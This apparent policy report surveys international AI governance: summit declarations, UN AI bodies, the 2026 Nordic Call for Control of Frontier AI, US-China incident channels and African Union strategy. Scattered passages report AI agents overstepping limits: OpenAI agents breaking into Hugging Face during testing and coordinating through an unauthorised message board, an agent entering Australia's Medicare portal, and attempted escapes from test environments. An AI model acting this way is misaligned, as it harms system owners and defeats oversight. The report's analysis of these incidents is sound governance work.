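| India | Many engineers, but outside the network | Limited experience with frontier labs | Outside both alliances, but has a border dispute with China |
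| Switzerland | Strong universities, but outside the network | Long experience of carrying messages between hostile states | Strong |

No state in the table has all three qualities, so a mixed team seems more promising than inspectors from a single state. Singapore or Switzerland could host the team, Britain could supply some of the testers, and each rival could reject a limited number of inspectors. The team could start with open-weight models, which involve few secrets. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. Chinese, British and American testers could repeat that test together in a third country, which would reveal any disagreement about the results before a treaty depended on them.

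## The AI summits from Bletchley to Geneva

Britain's AI Security Institute and the network of institutes around it grew out of a series of international summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted summits since. The number of countries signing the closing declaration has roughly tripled, while the declarations have gone from warning of catastrophe to leaving out the word "safety". The texts and their timing suggest that this change owes more to the priorities of the later hosts and the change of government in Washington than to the countries that joined later.

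### What governments signed

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | United Kingdom | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | France, with India | India |
| Countries signing, besides the EU | 28 | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | 58 | 86 at first, more later |
| Notable absences | Russia | China | United States, United Kingdom | No major AI power |
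| Words on catastrophic risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" | None | None |
| Company promises | Cooperate with governments on testing | Publish safety frameworks, and stop if risks are too high | No new safety promises in the statement | Share data on AI use, and test in more languages |
| What came of it | British institute, scientific report | Network of institutes, company frameworks | Platform for public-interest AI | Shared collections of AI uses and testing tools |

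The United States and China were among the signatories of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories recognised that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their commitments were mostly limited to research, cooperation and another meeting.

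Seoul produced a short declaration by leaders and, a day later, a longer statement by ministers. Both appear in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers' statement describes catastrophic risk more precisely than any other summit text. In it, the ministers treat a risk as potentially severe if a model could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the Paris summit. China took part in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but it is not among the signatories.

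The Paris statement contains no thresholds. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) calls for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praises the two earlier summits, but most of it is about digital divides, jobs, energy use and open models. The only specific risks that the signatories promised to keep addressing were those "to information integrity". The lack of thresholds is probably a bigger loss than the lack of warnings, because thresholds were the only thing governments had set themselves a deadline to work out.

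The warnings also disappeared in New Delhi. At Bletchley, governments had called a deeper understanding of the risks "especially urgent". *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) notes only that deepening understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it, while "voluntary" appears ten times. One newspaper headline misquoted the signatories as wanting "safe" AI, when they had agreed on "secure".

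India announced on 21 February that 86 countries had signed the declaration. The embassy's list has 87 countries, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund, and later counts go up to 92. The computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the declaration, telling AFP that the commitments might not be "entirely substantial" but it mattered that governments were making any at all (The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026)). Others found it too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026).

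### What companies promised

The most useful part of Bletchley was a smaller meeting on the second day, where ten countries and the EU agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to work together on testing new models before and after release. China did not attend that meeting. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records these plans and the launch of the British institute. The Carnegie Endowment credits the institute with giving Britain early access to Anthropic's Mythos models this year, and says that an AI assurance industry employing more than 12,500 people has developed around it.

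In Seoul, sixteen companies went further, each promising to publish a framework setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists China's Zhipu, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral and Cohere alongside the big American labs.

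The companies chose their own thresholds, and no outsider could enforce the promise, but it still had some effect. By the time of the Paris summit, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice later asked its signatories for similar commitments.

The thirteen companies that signed the New Delhi commitments promised much less. They agreed to publish anonymised usage data to help governments understand the effects on jobs and skills, and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Neither promise would require a company to hold back a dangerous model, though the testing could improve safety, since the institutes' joint exercise found that safeguards vary between languages.

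### What a host controls

A host government chooses the summit's themes, writes the first draft of the declaration and sends the invitations. South Korea shared all of these powers with Britain in 2024. President Yoon Suk-yeol opened the summit by proposing safety, innovation and inclusiveness as guiding values for AI (MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024)), and the leaders' declaration calls the same three "interrelated goals". Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* considered this broader consensus the summit's biggest achievement, because Bletchley had focused squarely on safety.

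The summit's outcomes also reflected the host's commercial interests. The ministers encouraged companies to use "low-power AI chips", which South Korean firms were developing and the country's science minister promoted in his closing remarks. Two South Korean companies, Naver and Samsung, signed the safety commitments alongside OpenAI and Google.

India had more practice because it had co-chaired the Paris summit. With France, it led a working group on AI governance of 29 states that met for seven months, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Singh and Verdier). For its own summit, India chose the theme of "impact" and set up seven working groups, only one of which dealt with safe and trusted AI. Others covered subjects such as skills, science and access to computing power. The summit drew more than twenty heads of state or government and over $200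 billion in investment announcements, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). Indian companies such as Sarvam and BharatGen signed the same commitments as the frontier labs.

Control of the draft may be a host's most valuable power, because little seems to change once delegations arrive. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a version that circulated in Brussels on 10 February, more than a week before the leaders met. It matches the final text almost word for word, with placeholders for the signatories' names. European officials also received the Paris statement three days before that summit opened. On the last day in New Delhi, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that "we are just trying to maximize the number" of endorsing countries (Common Dreams).

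India still had to give way on some points. *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group, describes how negotiators renamed a planned "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools, the "Trusted AI Commons". The declaration also omits "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. DGA Group attributes such changes to outside pressure but doesn't say whose. Hosting the summit also didn't guarantee attendance, and few Chinese participants came, although China signed the declaration.

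### Did more signatories dilute the safety agenda?

The simplest evidence for dilution is a word count. Singh and colleagues found fifteen references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, fourteen in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. The Paris and New Delhi texts also have the most signatories.

It is also plausible that adding governments might have this effect. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,500 written submissions made before a United Nations meeting on AI in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. A summit that invites more governments that want this help will probably spend more time on it.

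But a broad group can agree on strong language. Twenty-five of the 28 Bletchley countries, plus Mexico and New Zealand, signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. These 27 countries included Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, yet their statement described loss of control in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration had.

The later lists of signatories also make it hard to blame the newcomers. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 51 are on the embassy's list for New Delhi. Those 51 had endorsed "safe" AI a year earlier, so few of them probably needed the word removed. China had signed the Bletchley warning about catastrophe. The United States and Britain, the two governments that refused to sign in Paris, had both taken part in the summits from the start.

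#### The host's priorities

Donald Trump's election can't explain why France planned a summit mainly about topics other than safety. The Seoul texts of May 2024 already refer to the next meeting as the "AI Action Summit", and the working group that France and India led must have started by about July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Trump took office only three weeks before the summit, though his election may have affected the final wording.

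India's priorities had a similar effect. It wanted to show what AI could do for farmers, patients and schools, and to give poorer countries more say over the technology. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes how India widened the summit's scope to emphasise development. That explains why a declaration would include a lot about access and skills, but not why India would drop "inclusivity", which was part of its own case, or rename a safety project that one of its working groups had proposed.

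#### The change of government in Washington

Those changes fit American objections better. The United States gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The Independent's *UK and US said to have not signed leaders’ declaration* (2025) reported that American officials had raised concerns about wording said to include "sustainable and inclusive AI". Neither "sustainable" nor "inclusive" appears in the New Delhi declaration.

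The head of the American delegation in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, recalled that Vance had tried in Paris to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also said that the Trump administration would "totally reject global governance of AI". A day later, the United States was listed as a signatory to the summit text. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that the administration may be open to cooperation as long as it is voluntary. Alternatively, the Americans may have signed simply because the text imposed no obligations on them.

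Britain's refusal to sign in Paris seems to point the other way, since by its own account it stayed out because the text was too weak. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address national security (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. A year later, however, Britain signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less about governance and mentions security only in general terms. This makes Britain's explanation for Paris harder to accept, though ministers may have decided in the meantime that refusing to sign achieved nothing.

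#### Commercial competition

Competition is the hardest of the four causes to isolate because it was present at every summit. Governments used both later summits to attract investment. In New Delhi, the United States also promoted a programme to export American chips, cloud services and models. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* presents the Paris summit as a way to signal a commitment to accelerate AI and to adapt to political realities after the American election.

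The labs were already competing fiercely in May 2024, when sixteen companies promised not to build models they couldn't make safe enough. So competition probably affected the summits mostly indirectly, by giving France, India and the United States reasons to prefer a summit about growth.

Four summits are too few to measure the separate effects with any confidence. On this evidence, the hosts' priorities best explain why the subject changed in Paris, and American objections best explain why particular words disappeared in New Delhi. The number of signatories seems to matter less than which governments the host most wants to include. India got the United States back into the series, and the weaker wording was probably one of the concessions it made to do so. A host that mainly wants many signatories also has a reason to write a mild draft from the start, so that aim may have influenced the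 text before anyone signed.

### Geneva and the British G20 presidency

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of the technology. The host's plans therefore include safety again, although safe use is a narrower aim than safe development, the main concern at Bletchley.

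The Swiss government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge of the preparations. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. In April, Singh and colleagues had suggested that Switzerland start discussions on a CERN-like institution to audit AI models independently, which would give developing countries access to tests they can't afford to run. Gianotti knows well how governments share an expensive scientific institution, but her appointment doesn't mean that Switzerland has adopted the idea.

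The Swiss Federal Council expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and will not let sponsors influence the agenda or the political results (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). That is little money for a chance to write the first draft of a text that the United States and China may both sign.

Other governments will have the most influence before the summit begins. Switzerland is planning preparatory events and consultations open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. If Geneva follows the pattern of Paris and New Delhi, the declaration will be almost finished by early June. A government that wants to revive the thresholds promised in Seoul would need to propose wording and find supporters for it by the spring.

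The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026), and Japan has also offered to host. As president of the G20 in 2027, Britain will set the agenda and lead the drafting, much as a summit host does. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea, so these countries could discuss frontier AI there with far fewer governments than the summits now involve.

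Britain could try to reverse the shift that India began as G20 president in 2023 and put severe risks back on the agenda, using its institute's test results as evidence. Because the G20 normally works by consensus, Britain would have to choose between stronger wording and American support, as France and India did. When the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the other leaders adopted a declaration that covered AI governance (SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20’s Bridge Builder*). Britain could also proceed without the United States, but the text would then lack the support of the government with the most power over the leading American labs.

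## The United Nations and the 2026 call for control of frontier AI

All 193 members of the United Nations have a seat and a vote in its General Assembly, whereas a summit host can choose which governments to invite. For many small states, that vote is their only formal say in rules for AI. The Assembly has voted to set up two AI bodies, a panel of scientists and an annual discussion among governments. In September 2026, the leaders of twenty non-frontier states asked UN members to explore a more ambitious international institution, which could set standards for frontier models and help verify promises about them.

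### What the General Assembly can do

Most resolutions of the UN General Assembly are recommendations. Its members could vote to ask the United States to require tests of every frontier model, but the United States could ignore the request. The Assembly controls the UN's budget and can create new UN bodies. It can also adopt the text of a treaty, which binds only the states that join.

No member has a veto in the General Assembly. An ordinary resolution needs a majority of those voting, or 97 votes if all 193 members take part. Budget decisions and other important questions need two-thirds, or 129 votes. In 1996, at a conference that worked by consensus, India blocked a draft treaty banning nuclear tests. The treaty's supporters then took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force, because it needs ratification by 44 named countries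 and several of them, including the United States, China and India, have never ratified it.

The Security Council can issue orders that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto them. The Council could therefore impose limits on frontier AI only if the United States and China both voted for them or abstained.

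### The Scientific Panel

Both AI bodies began as recommendations from experts whom Secretary-General António Guterres brought together in 2023. Governments accepted the idea a year later in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain then led the negotiations on how the bodies would work. Neither country has a frontier lab, but as joint drafters they had some of the power that a summit host has over a declaration. They also needed a text that everyone would accept. The Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote in August 2025. The resolution covers only non-military AI, and under it the scientists are to inform policy without prescribing it.

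The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from any one country. The Secretary-General proposed the names, and in February 2026 the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American opposition would probably have blocked the panel in a body that worked by consensus.

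Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. They presented its first report in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also argued that countries differ partly in how much influence they have over AI's development, so access to finished models won't close the gap between them. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

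The panel summarises existing research and cannot make a lab hand over a model, so it depends on what labs, institutes and academics publish. Its reports can therefore be out of date. The first, for example, still used old figures for shares of computing power, 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

Shorter briefs on single topics can appear much faster. The panel published one on July's Hugging Face breach as the Assembly opened in September. The brief described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A government with no AI safety institute could get a scientific account of the breach within about two months, from a source that neither OpenAI nor the US government controls.

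### The Global Dialogue and its first session

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies, researchers and civil society together for two days a year, and by design they do not negotiate there. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from the regular UN budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and on staff from existing bodies. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

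All 193 UN member states could attend, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a first for an international forum on AI. The sessions covered the opportunities and effects of AI, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. Guterres called for a global governance system and for data centres to run entirely on renewable power by 2030. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mostly about adoption and growth.

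The session ended with a nonbinding summary by the co-chairs. They said that new declarations would not be enough and that progress would depend on practical work. At a Brookings discussion later that month, several participants were fairly positive, and more than one saw Geneva as poorer countries' first real chance to shape AI governance. Others thought the talk had been too abstract.

In January, Camelli and de Mooij proposed using the first two sessions to prepare a Global AI Governance Roadmap, with annexes for governments to negotiate. One annex would contain a common framework for testing frontier models, including shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. Norway paid for their study. The plan's main weakness is that the forum doesn't negotiate, so governments would have to open separate talks to agree on the annexes.

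Non-frontier states have little time to prepare for the Dialogue's second session, which takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that, so if these states want it to continue, they will have to propose a renewal to the Assembly. They probably have the votes, but another two-day session of speeches would do little for safety unless they also changed what the Dialogue can decide.

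### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began telephoning other leaders about AI in September, after warnings from people inside the labs. If three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, he argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), governments would have stepped in. On 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It contains three demands:

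1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation by experts who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

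The demand for independent evaluation goes further than the EU's AI Act, which lets developers test their own models. But the leaders addressed it to companies, although only governments can make a test mandatory. A rule about release also would not have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they did so during testing.

The third demand revives the thresholds that ministers meeting in Seoul had hoped to propose by early 2025. It is the most cautious of the three because governments can "explore" an institution for years without creating one.

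#### Counting the signatories

Published counts of the signatories range from 20 to 22. The launch list has 22 names, including Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission, and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. It therefore covers 20 countries, the figure given in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the total as 21 countries and the Commission. Either another government had joined overnight or the count included Finland twice. The Call remains open for endorsement, so there may now be more signatories than the launch list shows.

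Eleven of the 20 signatories are in Europe, or twelve with Türkiye. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Some reports described the signatories as mostly European, which is only just true. Only eight of the EU's 27 members signed in their own right.

The list includes several of the governments with the most leverage over frontier labs, but others are missing:

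| Source of influence | On the launch list | Not on the launch list |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supply chain | Netherlands, Germany | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Data centres | United Arab Emirates | Malaysia, Saudi Arabia |
| A large market | European Commission, Germany | India, Japan |
| Testing expertise | Singapore, Canada, Australia, Kenya | United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, France |
| A veto in the Security Council | None | United Kingdom, France |

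Among the countries that did not sign, Japan and South Korea may matter most because they hold important positions in the chip supply chain and have testing institutes. Some signatories, such as the Netherlands and the UAE, do have leverage, but they did not promise in the Call to use it. The list of signatories therefore gives little indication of what these governments would give up to act on their shared concern.

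A government whose name is missing did not necessarily object. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement through the G20, and he may have preferred to keep his own plan separate. In November, Britain and Norway agreed to share testing methods and look for ways their international initiatives could reinforce each other. Their agreement, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is also not legally binding.

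#### The Paris Call

France was also absent from the launch list, but seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced a second appeal, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its six state signatories were France and five countries from the September list: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

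The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) closes part of the gap in the September Call. Its signatories commit to follow safety standards set or recognised by national authorities "across the model lifecycle", with independent evaluation. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to build a shared public collection of test methods and results. This could help governments that can't afford their own tests.

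The official copy in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification" as areas that urgently need results, while the official Canadian copy leaves out verification. The omission may be an editing error, but it matters because verification is the hardest of the four for a lab to accept.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports criticism from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks force. It sets no shared limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Gaining the support of two leading American labs was still an achievement for six governments with no frontier lab between them, though the labs had already accepted similar duties under the EU's Code of Practice.

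### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its turn as Security Council president in September to convene a ministerial meeting on frontier AI two days after the Nordic launch. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

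The speakers included Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted to start with narrow agreements that any country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify commitments, common tests, and a notification system for incidents that affect global security. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for sharing threats. Bengio asked for a shared definition of an AI incident.

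Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was more worried about an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few countries or companies and everyone else. He called for more open-source AI and full disclosure of what agents do during an incident. His position was closer to the concerns of many poorer countries, although open models also make it harder to keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

The United States rejected the call. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology.

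China's ambassador, Fu Cong, defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology. He warned against forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique in the tech sector" and against unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He also urged countries to promote open-source models, which many Chinese labs release. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN.

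China and the United States clearly disagree about the UN, but how far they disagree about constraining their own labs is less clear. China gives up little by supporting UN oversight while the United States is blocking it, and neither country backed the September Call. Other states could test China's position with a specific proposal, such as Amodei's ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. The ban would add little to existing law, because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits developing such weapons by any means. But China's response to a request to let outsiders check compliance would show whether it is willing to act on its stated support.

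### What other governments asked for

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from governments outside the West and China. Speeches from Africa ranged widely, as did those from other regions.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took calls to slow frontier AI seriously. He added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", meaning that a few countries or companies should not use a slowdown to control everyone else's access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Barbados was due to host the Scientific Panel's second in-person meeting in November, giving it a more direct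 connection to the UN's work than most small states have.

These positions seem compatible with a catastrophic-risk agreement. Pakistan might accept limits on the most dangerous models if it kept access to safer ones and could see the evidence behind the limits. Mottley's demand is harder to meet quickly, because negotiations among 193 governments are slow. A smaller group could write a first draft, but it would have to let later members change it.

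India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, stressed "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. A rule requiring tests for models that reach a high capability threshold would affect almost none of India's present work. A cap on computing power might affect more of it, and India would probably see the cap as an attempt to keep late starters behind.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, took the least restrictive position. He promised "to not regulate preemptively" and to offer tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents. This policy could make Argentina a haven if other countries tightened their rules. The risk would depend on how many advanced chips Argentina could import.

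Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went furthest in the opposite direction by calling for a UN convention on AI. His foreign minister had also signed the September Call. A convention could take years to negotiate, and the United States and China could decline to join.

Japan and South Korea hinted at what they wanted instead. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi pointed to the Hiroshima Process, which Japan started, and President Lee Jae Myung proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits. Neither idea rules out joining the Call later, but each government seems to prefer a project it leads.

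### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also building an institution outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Its headquarters will probably be there too. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build their own AI and close an "intelligence gap", not as an exclusive club.

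Participants in the Brookings discussion were sceptical, noting that few high-level figures had signed, that no Western countries and few African ones had joined, and that the commitments were vague. Some thought China helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. Their scepticism is unsurprising, since Tanner and colleagues convened the discussion for a forum of mostly Western officials and experts, but 29 members is still few compared with the number of countries that would like help with AI.

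The organisation could be useful for safety if its members asked for more than models and training. China announced a plan in Shanghai for AI cooperation in eight areas, including security governance, and a Chinese government research academy has invited organisations worldwide to pool testing tools and benchmarks. A member state could propose that models shared through the organisation come with published test results, or that members report serious incidents to each other. China would find such a proposal harder to dismiss as Western containment if it came from inside its own organisation. A government in the American-led Pax Silica scheme could ask for the same things there.

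### The US-China dialogue

Before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, Bessent said the United States and China had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). After the talks, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

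The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The UN's two AI bodies can't take up the subject because their mandate excludes military AI.

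A direct channel between the United States and China is probably the most useful result of the September diplomacy. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, a quick message could stop China from mistaking the accident for an attack. The two governments can set up such a channel without waiting for the other 191 UN members to agree on the wording of an agreement. In July, participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the Assembly would achieve anything substantial unless the two countries first cooperated on a specific problem.

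But a bilateral channel between the United States and China would not necessarily keep other countries informed. When an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal in June, a US message to China would not have helped Australia. The countries that signed the September Call could begin sharing incident reports among themselves, as its second demand suggests. The European Commission already receives some reports under the AI Act, though it would need a legal way to pass on confidential details.

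These countries could also help write the definition of "incident" that Bengio asked for. A channel works badly if one government reports only successful attacks while the other reports every attempted escape from a test environment. Singapore could host technical talks on the definition, as it hosted AI safety researchers in 2025. Testers from both powers could classify the same past cases and compare their answers. The Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face would be good cases to start with.

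## The African Union and African governments

African states hold 54 of the 193 seats in the UN General Assembly. All 54 belong to the African Union (AU), which tries to get them to act together. The AU has had a continental AI strategy since 2024, and its Peace and Security Council has held three meetings on AI. In April 2026 the AU was still working on a common position, and that September African governments told the UN quite different things.

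### How the Union forms a position

The African Union Commission, the AU's permanent staff in Addis Ababa, drafts most AU policies with outside experts. Foreign ministers then adopt them in the Executive Council, and heads of state take up the most important questions in the Assembly. For example, Commission officials prepared the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) with experts from member states, regional economic blocs and the African Development Bank, and with technical support from UNESCO. The ministers adopted it in Accra in July 2024.

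The AU's founding treaty also gives it the task of promoting and defending "African common positions", according to the Institute for Security Studies' *PSC Report 185*. The best known is the Ezulwini Consensus of 2005, in which African governments agreed to ask for at least two permanent seats on the UN Security Council. They have largely kept to it for two decades, but Africa still has no permanent seat because any change to the UN Charter needs the consent of all five permanent members. A common position on frontier AI could meet a similar obstacle, since the United States and China would have to accept any limits on their labs.

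The AU's rules make its regulations and directives binding on members, while its recommendations, declarations and resolutions are only guidance. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and ratification can be slow. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it took nine years to collect the fifteen ratifications that brought the convention into force.

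The African Union's AI strategy is guidance for its member states. The AU leaves them the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out through national strategies, and only six of them had a stand-alone AI strategy at the time.

### Safety and security in the 2024 strategy

The AU's strategy covers fifteen areas, most of them about using AI for development in fields such as farming, health and education. Its section on safety and security starts from a narrow definition, under which a system is safe and secure if unauthorised people can't get into it, no data leaks out, and operators quickly find and contain any breach. A model that met these conditions would still count as safe if it helped a paying customer design a biological weapon.

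The same section lists broader dangers, most of which the AU borrows from a British government paper on generative AI. They include cyberattacks, fraud, child abuse images, synthetic media that erode trust in governments, and physical harm as AI enters infrastructure and military systems. The AU adds that an AI system could wrongly predict a conflict, leading each side to raise its guard in response to the other.

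To deal with these dangers, the AU planned to set up an expert group on AI, peace and security and to hold an annual conference on AI safety and security. It also planned a centre of excellence on the subject to study threats to political systems and critical infrastructure. It scheduled the selection of such centres for 2025 and 2026 and a review of the whole strategy for 2027.

The AU raises the most extreme risks in a recommendation that the Commission lead Africa's part in global debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The recommendation doesn't explain what these risks are or what Africa should ask for. The AU is more specific about why Africans are often missing from such debates. Most of the meetings take place in rich countries, where travel is expensive, and some of the continent's best experts have moved abroad.

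### The Kigali declaration and later decisions

In April 2025 Rwanda hosted the first Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, where governments endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Its most prominent promise was a $60 billion fund for African AI, with money from public, private and charitable sources. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that the declaration contained little about safety compared with the AU's strategy.

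The summit also endorsed an Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, had started the Council, according to Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. Smart Africa is separate from the AU, so more than one body can now claim to coordinate African AI policy. Some researchers want the Council to create a regional AI safety taskforce.

The AU has dealt with AI risks mainly through its Peace and Security Council, a group of fifteen member states that handles conflicts. Under the Council's founding protocol, all AU members agree to carry out its decisions. The Council discussed AI in June 2024, March 2025 and April 2026. In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) describe how these meetings shifted from enthusiasm about what AI could do for peace towards concern about misuse and dependence on foreign technology. They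 work at Amani Africa, a think tank in Addis Ababa that follows the Council closely.

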